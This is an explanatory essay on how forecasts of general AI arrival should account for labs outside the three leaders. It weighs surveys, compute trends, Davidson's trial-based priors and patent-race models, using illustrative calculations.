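# How much weight labs outside the lead deserve in forecasts of general AI

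## What does it mean to give a lab weight in an AGI forecast?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Governments, companies and researchers plan around guesses at when it will arrive. The more careful guesses are timeline forecasts, which are probability distributions over the arrival date. Forecasters rarely publish the whole distribution. They usually give only a point or two from it, most often the median, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to exist.

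Most forecasters watch a few leading companies. Many other groups also do AI research, including start-ups with billions of dollars and no product, university departments, car makers, and loose collaborations that train models in the open. Forecasters give one of these groups weight when they let facts about it change how likely they think each AGI arrival date is. A lab has no weight if the forecaster would publish the same forecast without knowing the lab existed.

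### The date depends on the definition

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of researchers who had published on AI when machines would be able to do every task better or more cheaply than people, and when they would be able to take over every occupation. The median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note this 69-year gap in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, and add that a change of wording can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours finds the gap hard to explain, since an occupation is only a bundle of tasks. The respondents may have imagined that people would still want human priests, or they may not have thought very hard about the question.

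Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has a question that uses another definition of AGI, under which an AI must meet four conditions, including one that involves robotics. In December 2024, the users' median forecast was 2031. 80,000 Hours thinks this test is both too strict and too lax, because a system could do most office work but fail the robotics condition, or meet all four conditions but still be unable to complete a long project.

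Definitions account for only part of the disagreement. In 2022, a group of superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting political events, used the Metaculus definition and gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by about 2047. By the end of 2024, Metaculus users gave it the same chance of arriving by 2027. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts explains some of that difference, but Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, working in the same organizations from the same data, reach very different conclusions.

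Some people define AGI so loosely that it has already arrived or nearly has. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites speculation by Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, that some current models already amount to a kind of AGI. In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, called the newest Claude model "almost" AGI, according to thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. More capable models may not settle such disputes. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), when researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model, people largely agreed on what the model could do but argued over whether that counted as general intelligence.

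A forecaster's definition of AGI settles much of the question of how much weight the other labs deserve. If Mollick's "almost" is right, the companies now in front will get there before the others have much time to catch up. If AGI means that machines can do every job, and the survey's estimate of 2116 is roughly right, a list of today's best companies is nearly useless.

### Compute and methods

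Most forecasts based on a model rather than a poll track two inputs. One is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a public database of training compute for systems going back to 1950. Training compute has been growing about five-fold a year, according to Globaia's presentation of Epoch's data.

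The other input is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data that yield a better model from the same training compute. The two inputs multiply. If next year's model gets five times the compute of this year's, and better methods make each operation twice as effective, the result is the model that this year's methods would have produced with ten times the compute. Forecasters often call that product effective compute. To make a compute-centric forecast, a forecaster extends hardware and spending trends, makes some allowance for better methods, and estimates when effective compute will pass whatever level they think AGI requires.

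A small lab that could never pay for the compute can still contribute the other input, methods. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Safe Superintelligence, one of the best-funded start-ups in the field, has raised about $8 billion in total, by the count in FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*. But once somebody publishes a method, rivals can use it for free, a benefit economists call a spillover.

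### Who leads, and who else is there

Here, a leading lab is a developer whose models have held the top score on a broad capability index in the past two years. A broad index combines many tests into one score, so a model can't come first by being good at only one thing. According to Epoch AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index uses at least four test results per model, drawn from more than three dozen tests. GPT-5 scores 150 on this index, and the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

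Three companies pass the test at the end of 2026: OpenAI, Google (through Google DeepMind) and Anthropic. Nobody else set a record in Epoch AI's scores between the end of 2024 and August 2026, when the data end. The same three companies led a second index in November, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon just behind, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

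The test uses a two-year window because a lab's rank can change sharply within months. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the labs in early September, Google came seventh, behind Meta, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) and the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. By November Google had taken first place and then lost it to Anthropic, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports. A test based only on the latest ranking would have excluded Google and then readmitted it within three months.

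Any such line is a bit arbitrary at the edge. In July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 scored 146.9 on Epoch's index, when the record was 147.5. That difference is well inside the margin of error, but xAI still doesn't count as a leading lab. The test also gives no score to a lab that keeps its models to itself, however good they are.

Every other group doing AI research is a non-leading lab, whatever its size or aim. It helps to sort these groups by their aims.

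A challenger lab says that it aims at general intelligence and has raised money for that aim. Safe Superintelligence is the plainest case. Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI, announced it in June 2024 with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", words that Rosenberg and Kotite, in *The Rise of the NeoLab*, quote from the launch. (Superintelligence means AI well beyond human ability, so the aim takes in AGI on the way.)

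A product lab is a company's AI group whose stated purpose is a particular product or service, such as driving, translation or phones. Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos backs and co-runs, fits this definition a little loosely. It applies AI to the manufacture of cars, spacecraft and other hardware, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025).

University and open-source groups mostly publish what they find. At Stanford, Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin have worked on test-time training, in which a model keeps learning after deployment.

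Some labs fall between the groups. Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, avoided mentioning AGI or superintelligence in its launch announcement, according to The Decoder, but FutureSearch counts it among the companies pursuing AGI. UA.News' *Jeff Dean’s AI startup raises $1.2 billion* reports that Discovery Loop, the new company of Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, has just closed a seed round of that size and wants AI that can solve problems in machine learning, science and engineering. That goal could describe AGI or a very good research tool.

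### Three ways to change a forecast

A lab outside the lead may reach AGI first. AGI arrives when any one lab builds it, so each additional lab with a real chance makes the expected date somewhat earlier. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives Safe Superintelligence a 10% chance of having a frontier model by November 2027 and a 50% chance by April 2031. A frontier model here means roughly one of the five best in the world, so a lab's chance of reaching AGI first must be smaller than its chance of having a frontier model.

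A lab's ideas may also speed up the leaders. If test-time training works at the scale of the largest models and OpenAI or Anthropic adopts it, AGI would come sooner, and from one of those two companies, without anyone at Stanford having trained a large model. Similarly, FutureSearch suggests that if Discovery Loop does automate research, the company may sell the result to whoever goes on to build AGI.

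Finally, a lab's results may be evidence of how hard or expensive a capability is to achieve. OpenAI held the record on Epoch's index in February 2026 with 156.2, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading AI firms in China together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. A forecaster who believed that only the leaders' budgets could buy such a score would need to revise that belief. How much to revise it is less clear. Kimi K3 is better evidence of the cost of repeating a result than of getting it first, because a follower knows the result is possible and may have got partway there by copying.

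These routes come apart, and a single verdict on whether a lab "matters" hides the difference. Take the Stanford work again. Choi and Guestrin have founded a company, Noeri, on the strength of it, with $110 million from investors. At Anthropic's rate of spending that would pay for about one day of compute. Their chance of arriving first is close to nil, yet their methods could still save a leading lab months of work. (That they open up new capabilities is, so far, the claim of a company's press release.)

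Safe Superintelligence is nearly the opposite. It has a small but real chance of arriving first, and it deliberately releases nothing. As long as its work stays secret, the leaders can't borrow its ideas and forecasters can't learn much from its results.

A lab's results remain useful as evidence even if the lab does nothing more. If Moonshot closed tomorrow, a forecaster could still learn just as much from Kimi K3's score about what that level of ability costs. The other two routes, the lab's ideas and its chance of coming first, matter only through what the lab does or passes on. Evidence can also push a forecast later. Thinking Machines had experienced people and more than $2 billion, and its first large model, Inkling, scored 148.7 in July 2026, slightly below GPT-5's score eleven months earlier. That is mild evidence that the frontier is hard to reach even for people who have worked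 there. A lab that competes or shares ideas will normally make general AI arrive sooner, although one that hires away the leaders' best researchers might slow them down.

### "Leading" describes a moment

A list of leading labs describes the recent past, but a forecast is about a date that may be far off. Anthropic was once a breakaway start-up too, founded by former OpenAI executives. According to Epoch AI, it spent $433 million on compute in 2023, far less than Safe Superintelligence has since raised. A forecaster who gave weight only to that year's biggest spenders could easily have left out Anthropic, which is now at the top of the table. The comparison makes today's start-ups look better placed than they are, though, because the leaders' spending has grown so much since then.

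How much this matters depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. FutureSearch has estimated when each of six well-funded start-ups will first have a frontier model, and its medians run from April 2031 to June 2039. Ineffable Intelligence has one of the later medians, October 2036. Investors value it at $5 billion, and it hopes to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, as Kahn reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). If FutureSearch's medians hold and AGI comes in 2031, the Metaculus median, hardly any of the six will have a frontier model by then. If AGI instead comes in 2047, the median date in the researchers' survey for AI that can do every task, all six will have had frontier models for years.

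FutureSearch expects OpenAI or Anthropic to have built superintelligence before any of the six has "anything serious". That conclusion depends heavily on its early date for AGI. Someone who expects AGI in the 2040s can't rely on it and needs a separate forecast of who will be leading by then.

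## Which labs do existing forecasts already count?

Before adding weight for labs outside the lead, a forecaster should check which labs the forecast already counts. Few forecasters say which labs they count, but readers can usually tell from the data they chose.

### Trend lines through the best models

The simplest forecasts extend a trend line through the best models' scores. One widely used measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. METR is a research organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own. It pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them, and runs each model six times on every task.

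When METR (2026) updated the tasks in January, it found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. It rescored only 14 of the 33 models it had scored before. Developers had withdrawn some of the rest, and others had been so far behind the frontier when released that they were unlikely to change the trend.

The log lists tests of models from labs outside the lead, including xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. xAI's Grok 4 may even have held the record on the older tasks. It had a horizon of 109 minutes in July 2025, against 94 for OpenAI's o3, the best earlier model in METR's table, but the margin of error on Grok 4 runs from 48 minutes to 235. GPT-5 passed it a month later with 138 minutes. The new table has no updated figure for Grok 4, but this should barely affect the trend, since its score fell between those of two OpenAI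 models released a few months apart.

Epoch AI fits trend lines to its Capabilities Index in much the same way. It fits one line to 13 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to ten models without that ability. Each model had the top score for its type when it came out, and all 23 came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The dataset also has scores for more than a hundred other models, but they don't affect the slope of either line.

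A very good model from an obscure lab might go unnoticed for a while. METR warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and Epoch AI says it tests smaller models less consistently because it prioritizes frontier models. But the delay is short for well-known labs. Epoch AI had a score for Moonshot's Kimi K3 within seven weeks of its release.

### Why adding outside ideas can count them twice

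These trends already reflect work done outside the leading labs, because a leading lab trains its next model with every useful method it can find, whoever invented it. The 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index therefore come from the leaders' money, their own ideas and the ideas they borrowed. Anyone who extends the line assumes that outside ideas will keep arriving at about the usual rate.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the top score rises 14 points a year, and 4 of those points come from ideas borrowed from outside labs. If a forecaster expects AGI when the score is 42 points higher than today, the trend puts AGI three years away. If the forecaster then adds 4 points a year for the outside labs, the rate becomes 18 points a year and the wait falls to two years and four months. AGI now appears eight months closer only because the forecaster counted the borrowed ideas twice.

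A rate of 18 would be right if the forecaster expected borrowing to double, from 4 points a year to 8. To justify changing the rate, the forecaster has to believe that outside labs will contribute more than they used to, or less, for instance because universities can no longer afford useful experiments. Evidence that outside labs contribute a lot isn't enough.

Epoch AI has also split the frontier trend into gains from more training compute and gains from better software. This split doesn't show which labs the gains came from, because methods from Stanford and from inside OpenAI both count as better software.

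A straight-line forecast does leave out breaks in the trend. Epoch AI finds that the best non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year, against 14 for the best reasoning models. A forecaster extending the non-reasoning line would have expected a top score of about 144 in June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, so this break is not a reason to watch other labs. But a forecaster who thinks an outside lab will cause the next break can add weight for that lab without double counting. A forecaster can also do this for an outside lab whose own model scores well above the line.

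### Forecasts from repeated trials

Tom Davidson made a forecast that uses no model scores at all. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, around the time AI research began. Once a year this person hears how many researchers and how much compute the field has, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what chance the person should give AGI by the end of 2036. (By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.)

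He treats the history of AI as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Every failure is a reason to lower the estimate of that chance. The simplest version, a rule from the mathematician Laplace, gives AGI a 20% chance by 2036, but it also implies that the field had a 50% chance of success in its first year. Davidson finds that absurd and starts from 1 in 300 instead, after considering how often serious research fields achieve their most ambitious aims. With his preferred settings the calculation comes down to

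chance of AGI = future trials ÷ (299 + failed trials + future trials)

If each calendar year is a trial, there were 64 failures between 1956 and 2020, and 16 more trials follow by 2036. That gives a probability of 16 ÷ 379, or 4.2%. The starting probability matters more than anything else in the calculation, and it is largely a guess. A start of 1 in 100 gives 8.9%, and 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5%.

A trial need not be a year, however, and the choice settles whose work counts.

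| What counts as one trial | Whose work counts | Chance of AGI by 2036: low, central, high |
|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | Nobody's in particular, as long as research continues | 1%, 4%, 9% |
| A 1% rise in all the years of work that AI researchers have ever done | Every researcher's, equally | 2%, 8%, 15% |
| A 1% rise in the largest training compute so far | Only the record-holder's | 2%, 15%, 22% |

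The central estimate is higher further down the table because researcher numbers, and especially compute, have grown quickly, so each year contains more trials. The increase from 8% to 15% is not the effect of leaving out the smaller labs.

Davidson had no good headcount for the researcher version, so he used the number of peer-reviewed AI papers, which had grown by about 11% a year. This measure gives a lot of weight to a professor who publishes constantly and none to a secretive company like Safe Superintelligence. At that growth rate, each year contains about two and a half times as many trials as it would in a typical research field. The 64 past years count as 159 and the 16 future years as 40, so the formula gives 40 ÷ 498, or 8%.

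This version includes outside labs as fully as any method could, but they have very little influence on its forecast. Suppose the count had missed the AI teams at car makers and phone companies, which had always made up a tenth of the field. Adding them would raise the past and future totals in the same proportion, so the number of 1% steps and the forecast would stay the same. Outside labs can change the forecast only by making the whole field grow faster, and even growth of 16% a year would raise the chance only to 9.7%. No steady growth rate would raise it above 20%, because a faster-growing field also has more past failures.

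In the compute version, by contrast, a trial takes place only when somebody trains a model with more compute than anyone has used before, so a hundred labs working at half that scale add nothing. Davidson would have preferred to use the total compute in all AI research, which would have counted every lab, but that is harder to measure. Forecasters would therefore be reading too much into the 15% if they took it as a considered judgement that only the biggest lab matters.

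Davidson estimates about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. He put 30% of the initial weight on each kind of trial and 10% on AGI being impossible. Other settings he finds plausible give 1% to 18%. His method imagines a person in isolation who never hears how good the models have become, so a forecaster in 2026 shouldn't rely on the 8%. The method is more useful for showing how the choice of data can include or exclude most of the field.

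### The biggest budget

In a 2020 draft, Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's, forecast when somebody could afford the compute to train a transformative AI system. Her method is known as biological anchors because she based her estimates of the required compute on biology. Davidson borrows her figure for evolution, 10^41 FLOP, which is meant to cover the computation in every animal nervous system that led up to humans. He compares it with 10^24 FLOP, the figure for what one human brain does by the age of 30.

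Under this approach, the date depends on when a lab is able and willing to pay for the required compute. Davidson puts the high end of Cotra's tentative spending forecast at $100 billion for a single training run by 2036. A poorer lab reaches the required compute later, so it never sets the date. Its ideas can still affect the forecast through the allowance for better methods. If the forecaster bases that allowance on past progress across the field, it already includes ideas from labs outside the lead, as the trend lines do.

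Leaving out the poorer labs changes the forecast date little compared with the uncertainty over which compute anchor is right. If training compute keeps growing five-fold a year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute is about 17 months behind, while the anchors of 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP are 24 years apart.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, narrows the focus further, to one fictional leading company. A related forecast, cited by 80,000 Hours, gave superhuman AI programmers roughly a 25% chance of arriving in 2027. In this kind of scenario, other labs can speed up the leader or supply it with ideas, but the date depends on the leader's own progress. That simplification is reasonable if AI soon does much of the work of AI research, because the company with the best AI would then pull further ahead. It is less reasonable if that feedback turns out to be weak,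 or if the leader sells its best research tools to everyone else.

### Whose opinions do the surveys count?

Surveys usually give each person's opinion the same weight, regardless of employer. In the survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, a university lecturer's answer counted as much as an OpenAI engineer's. In one sense, then, surveys give outside labs a lot of weight. But respondents were forecasting progress across the whole field, including the leaders, and nobody can tell how much an answer like 2047 reflects progress they expected outside the leading labs. A forecaster who starts from a survey and then adds something for outside labs may be counting them twice, and unlike with a trend line, there is no way to check.

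Surveys also differ in whom they sample. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) describes a poll of 21 people at a 2009 conference on general AI. Eleven were academics, six of them PhD students, and only two were researchers at major corporations. Their median estimate of when AI would have an even chance of passing a Turing test, which requires holding a conversation like a person, was 2040. AI Impacts notes that people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about the subject.

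Company leaders expected AGI sooner than anyone else did. In January 2025 they were predicting it in two to five years, according to 80,000 Hours, which interprets this as roughly a 25% chance by 2026. Published researchers in 2023 gave the same chance by about 2032. Also in 2023, Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record and a strong interest in AI, gave a 28% chance by 2030. The 33 superforecasters polled in 2022 knew less about AI and were far more cautious, but they also made predictions about the growth of training compute that have since proved wrong.

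The forecasts of company leaders and published researchers differ by six years, but the two groups answered under conditions too different to attribute the gap to working at a leading lab. The researchers answered more than a year earlier and were given a definition, while the leaders were mostly speaking in public with no agreed definition. A fair test would ask staff at leading labs and elsewhere the same question on the same day, and would also ask what they had seen of unreleased models and how much company stock they owned.

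### Are people outside the lead better witnesses?

The usual argument for listening to outsiders is that they have less incentive to promote AGI. Leaders of AI companies raise money on the promise of AGI, and people who doubt that AGI is near are unlikely to end up running such companies. But these leaders have also seen models that the public hasn't, and 80,000 Hours judges that they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic.

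Researchers in general have instead expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code by around 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest, and perhaps by 2023. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their median date for AI that can do every task moved 13 years earlier. Some may be poor forecasters, since knowing one type of algorithm well helps little in predicting a whole field. Still, a shift of that size in one year suggests that many had no idea what was coming.

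Some outsiders have as much to sell as the leaders do. The founder of a challenger lab has to persuade investors that AGI is close enough to be worth funding and that OpenAI won't get there first, which is at least as strong a motive as Sam Altman's. A professor has less money at stake, but may have spent twenty years on an approach that the leaders ignore.

The 2009 conference attendees had no leading lab to promote, but they still weren't neutral about what would work. A strong majority thought that designs combining several techniques were more likely to be critical to AGI than any narrow technical approach. They also thought that an extra $100 billion of funding would bring the dates forward by only a few years, though a typing error meant that some of them were asked about $1 billion. The first answer is hard to score, since today's systems join a large neural network to search engines,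 calculators and other programs. The second looks doubtful now that Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure.

Insiders' forecasts are probably more reliable than outsiders' for the next two or three years, because a forecaster can correct for a bias whose direction is known. If company leaders usually predict dates that are too early, a forecaster can add a few years, which is roughly what 80,000 Hours does. There is no similar correction for someone who hasn't seen the next model. But insiders have less of an advantage for later dates. Having used an unreleased model in 2026 tells a person very little about 2045, and an informed outsider's guess about dates that far off is worth about as much as an insider's.

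### Asking who will be first

The Metaculus question *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, by the user MaxR, asks whether that group will be part of a university. In a copy of the page from October 2024 or somewhat later, 92 people had answered, and their median forecast was 4%. Forecasts on separate Metaculus questions were 89% for a for-profit corporation, 10% for a government project and 10% for a non-profit.

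Those last three figures add up to 109%, before adding the 4% for universities. Some of the excess may come from overlap, since many universities are themselves non-profits or belong to a state. Different people may also have answered each question, with nobody reconciling the results. The 4% is a rough number from a small crowd of Metaculus users, who seem to be unusually keen on AI. It shows that few of them expected a university to win, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from 2%.

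The 89% covers every for-profit start-up and car maker as well as OpenAI and Google, so it doesn't distinguish the leaders from their challengers. FutureSearch's forecasts for six start-ups come closer to making that distinction, but they are about frontier models rather than AGI. A university that supplied the decisive idea to Google would still count as a "no" on MaxR's question.

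## How far does counting another lab move the expected date?

How far the expected date moves when a forecaster adds omitted labs depends on how the labs' work is related. If the labs succeed or fail independently, each one adds another chance of success, and a group of them can bring the expected date forward by many months. If they are all waiting for the same advances, a lab that trails the leaders barely changes the date. A lab that will never build AGI can still bring it closer by supplying ideas. A small model of each case shows where these differences come from, but the inputs are illustrative, so the results are not estimates.

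### Labs that race independently

Suppose that each lab has a constant hazard rate, meaning the probability per year that it builds AGI, given that it hasn't done so yet. A lab with hazard rate h has a chance of e^(−ht) of still having failed after t years. If the labs are independent, the chance that all of them have failed is the product of their separate chances, so the hazard rates add:

chance of no AGI after t years = e^(−Ht), where H = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …

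The median wait is ln 2 ÷ H, or 0.693 ÷ H. The average wait is 1 ÷ H, which is longer because a few of the possible waits are very long. A lab's chance of being first is its share of the total, h ÷ H.

If three leading labs each have a hazard rate of 5% a year for reaching general AI, their combined rate is 15% and the median wait is 0.693 ÷ 0.15, or 4.6 years. Adding ten other labs at 0.3% each raises the total to 18% and shortens the median wait to 3.9 years, a difference of about nine months. The chance that one of the ten comes first is 3 ÷ 18, or 17%. Adding only one of them would bring the median forward by about a month.

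The date depends here on the labs' combined hazard rate, not on how many there are. One lab with a hazard rate of 3% would change the date as much as the ten do, so a long list of start-ups is weak evidence unless the forecaster can say something about each one's chances. The 15% also has to be a figure for the leaders alone, or the forecaster would count the ten labs twice.

Economists developed this kind of model to study races for patents. Loury set out an early version in *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), and Lee and Wilde reformulated it under the same title in 1980. In both models, each firm chooses how much to spend on research, spending more makes a discovery more likely at any moment, and the first firm to succeed wins the prize.

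The constant hazard rate keeps the mathematics simple, but as Doraszelski (2003) points out, it also means that what a firm has learned from past research makes no difference to its current efforts. In this model, a lab that has worked on AGI for ten years is no closer than it was on its first day. So if one of the ten outsiders wins, the leaders still have an average of 6.7 years to go, just as they had at the start.

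That is why the outsiders move the date so much. In any race, the average time saved by counting an outsider is

time saved = chance the outsider is first × average margin when it is

Here that is 17% of 6.7 years, or 1.1 years, so the average wait falls from 6.7 years to 5.6. The median falls less because it is shorter to begin with. A margin of 6.7 years is hard to believe. By the same logic, once one of the three leaders had built AGI, the other two would need ten years on average before either matched it. Yet by July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten the record score OpenAI set in February 2026.

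Moonshot may have copied some of what it needed, so that short gap doesn't prove that the labs' chances are linked. Better evidence would be cases where two labs made the same advance within a few weeks of each other, too soon for either to have copied. If such cases are common, the labs are probably waiting on the same things, and a forecaster should not treat an extra lab as an independent chance.

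### Labs that wait for the same advances

In his Oxford thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure*, Vickers (1985) made an early criticism of the economists' assumption of independence. He objected that their models usually treat rival firms' technical uncertainties as completely uncorrelated, and that they miss much of the nature of a race. When he modeled the uncertainties as partly correlated, he found that fewer firms stay in the competition as the correlation rises.

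A simple model of shared difficulty uses one uncertain date, the leader's, to represent everything the labs have in common, such as better chips or a missing idea. The follower's date is the leader's date plus a gap of some months. The gap varies, and if it is negative, the follower arrives first.

Suppose the gap follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean m of 12 months and a standard deviation s of 9 months. Then

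chance the follower is first = Φ(−m/s)

expected time saved = s × φ(m/s) − m × Φ(−m/s)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and φ(x) is the height of the curve at x. With these inputs, m/s is 1.33, Φ(−1.33) is 0.091 and φ(1.33) is 0.164, so the follower is first 9% of the time. The time saved is 9 × 0.164 − 12 × 0.091, or about 0.4 months, which is less than two weeks.

This follower has a 9% chance of being first, but when it wins, it wins by only about four months on average, because the leader was close to finishing too. Counting it therefore brings the expected date forward by 9% of four months, or about 0.4 months. In the independent race, a lab with the same 9% chance would have brought the average date forward by about seven months, because the leaders would have had years still to go. A forecaster can almost leave this follower out when estimating the date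 of AGI, but should take it seriously when estimating who will build it.

Several such followers would move the expected date more than one does. But ten of them can save at most ten times what one saves, a total of just under four months, no matter how their gaps are related.

The result depends heavily on the spread of the gap. The mean is 12 months in every row of this table.

| Standard deviation of the gap | Chance the follower is first | Expected time saved |
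|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2% | 0.05 months |
| 9 months | 9% | 0.4 months |
| 12 months | 16% | 1.0 month |
| 18 months | 25% | 2.7 months |

If the spread in the lag triples from 6 months to 18, counting the other lab brings the expected date forward more than fifty times as far. So even with a well-measured average lag, a forecaster also needs to know how much the lag has varied from one capability to another.

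Even then, past lags can mislead, because a follower can catch up with the leader by copying but can't overtake it that way. A lab whose lag varies between 3 and 21 months will never come first if it closes the gap only by copying, yet the bell curve assumes that it sometimes will. The most useful evidence is a record of how often a trailing lab has reached something new before the leaders, and by how many months.

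The model also assumes that the follower keeps going. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* analyses a case in which a firm's hazard rate depends on how long it has been doing research, and two firms would both lose money if they both continued until the discovery. In that case, even a tiny head start keeps the second firm out. AGI doesn't fit that case very well, since investors have funded labs that are years behind, perhaps because they expect coming second, or selling the company, to be profitable too.

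Vickers adds uncertainty to a race with several stages and finds that firms try hardest when they are close together. In one version, both firms keep working after one takes the lead, but with much less effort. If AI companies behave the same way, a challenger just behind OpenAI could bring AGI forward without winning, because OpenAI would work harder. Neither the independent race nor the bell curve includes this effect. It is probably small while three leading labs are already competing closely, and it would matter more if one of them took a clear lead.

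### Labs that supply ideas

For a lab that only supplies ideas, the forecaster can ask how much longer the same progress would take without them. Suppose that training compute grows five-fold a year and that better methods make each operation three times as effective. Effective compute then grows fifteen-fold a year. Growth rates that multiply are easier to divide up as logarithms, which add:

log₁₀ 5 + log₁₀ 3 = 0.699 + 0.477 = 1.176 a year

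Five years of this comes to 5.88, a growth in effective compute of about 760,000 times.

Now suppose that 40% of the gain from methods comes from outside the leading labs. That is 0.4 × 0.477, or 0.191 a year. Suppose also that the leaders would have found half of this for themselves in time, or got it from somebody else, so that only the other half, 0.095, depends on the outside labs. Without them, progress would be 1.176 − 0.095, or 1.081 a year, and the time needed for the same five years of progress would be

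5.88 ÷ 1.081 = 5.4 years

In this example, the outside labs bring the expected date forward by a little over five months. The effect is modest because compute supplies 59% of the yearly progress and the leaders' own methods another 24%. Outside ideas supply 16%, and half of that is replaceable.

All the outside labs together save those five months. A single lab that supplied a tenth of the outside ideas would save about two weeks over the five years, even if it never trained a large model. That is roughly as much as the follower with a 9% chance of being first would save.

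However, a forecaster who has extended a trend line shouldn't subtract five months from the date, because the trend already includes borrowed ideas. The 5.4-year figure is for a case where the supply of those ideas stops.

The estimate depends most on the assumed share of ideas that come from outside labs and the share of those that nobody else would have found in time. The first can be measured by tracing where the methods in leading models came from, but the second is much harder because it depends on what would have happened without the outside labs. Losing those labs would cause no delay if the leaders would have found all the ideas themselves, and would turn the five years into six if they would have found none.

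### Would somebody else have had the idea?

People have often made the same discovery independently. Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley both discovered oxygen in about 1774, and John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each predicted Neptune's position, Adams in 1845 and Le Verrier in 1846. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), Ogburn and Thomas collected 148 such cases and concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor.

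In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton calls a discovery that several people make independently a multiple. His boldest claim, quoted in the University of Turku blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*, is that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples". When only one person seems to have made a discovery, he argues, the others stopped looking once they heard the news. The historian John Hedley Brooke considers it one of Merton's more plausible arguments that scientists would hardly worry so much about being first if nobody else were close.

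If Merton is right, losing an outside lab would matter little, because somebody else would soon have its ideas. But a forecaster needs to know how soon, and a list of multiple discoveries doesn't settle that. Ogburn and Thomas list both Kant and Laplace as having had the idea that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas. Kant published it in 1755 and Laplace 41 years later, in 1796. A replacement that took that long would come too late to affect a ten-year forecast.

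The lists also leave out every discovery that nobody repeated. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of attempts to measure it, that such lists can show that independent discovery is possible but not how common it is. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. Assuming that people were on average halfway through their projects, Clancy puts the risk at about 2.5% per project.

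The best data on how often separate teams pursue the same discovery come from structural biology, where teams deposit their protein models in a shared database before they publish. In 2.9% of cases, more than one team had been working independently on the same or a closely related protein. For American patents, a generous count of rival claims to the same invention gives only 0.02%.

Clancy uses these rates to estimate roughly how long a lost idea would stay lost. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years is 54% to 67%. But important ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the database drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If the chance for an important idea is 10% a year, as Clancy guesses, the chance that it is still unpublished after 20 years falls to 12%.

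These rates change the answer to the example above a good deal. The rates in the last two rows are illustrative, and the 13% rate gives the original assumption of a half.

| Chance per year that somebody else finds the idea | Share still missing after five years | Time needed for five years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 88% | 5.8 years |
| 10% | 59% | 5.5 years |
| 13% | 50% | 5.4 years |
| 30% | 17% | 5.1 years |

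This is only a rough guide, because it gives every idea a full five years to turn up again, when an idea due in the fourth year would have only one. AI research also moves faster than protein research, and many people work on its best-known problems, so the higher rates may be more accurate for ideas that are obviously valuable. They are much less plausible for ideas that looked unpromising until they worked. Clancy thinks these are the ideas in real danger of being lost, because few people are looking for them.

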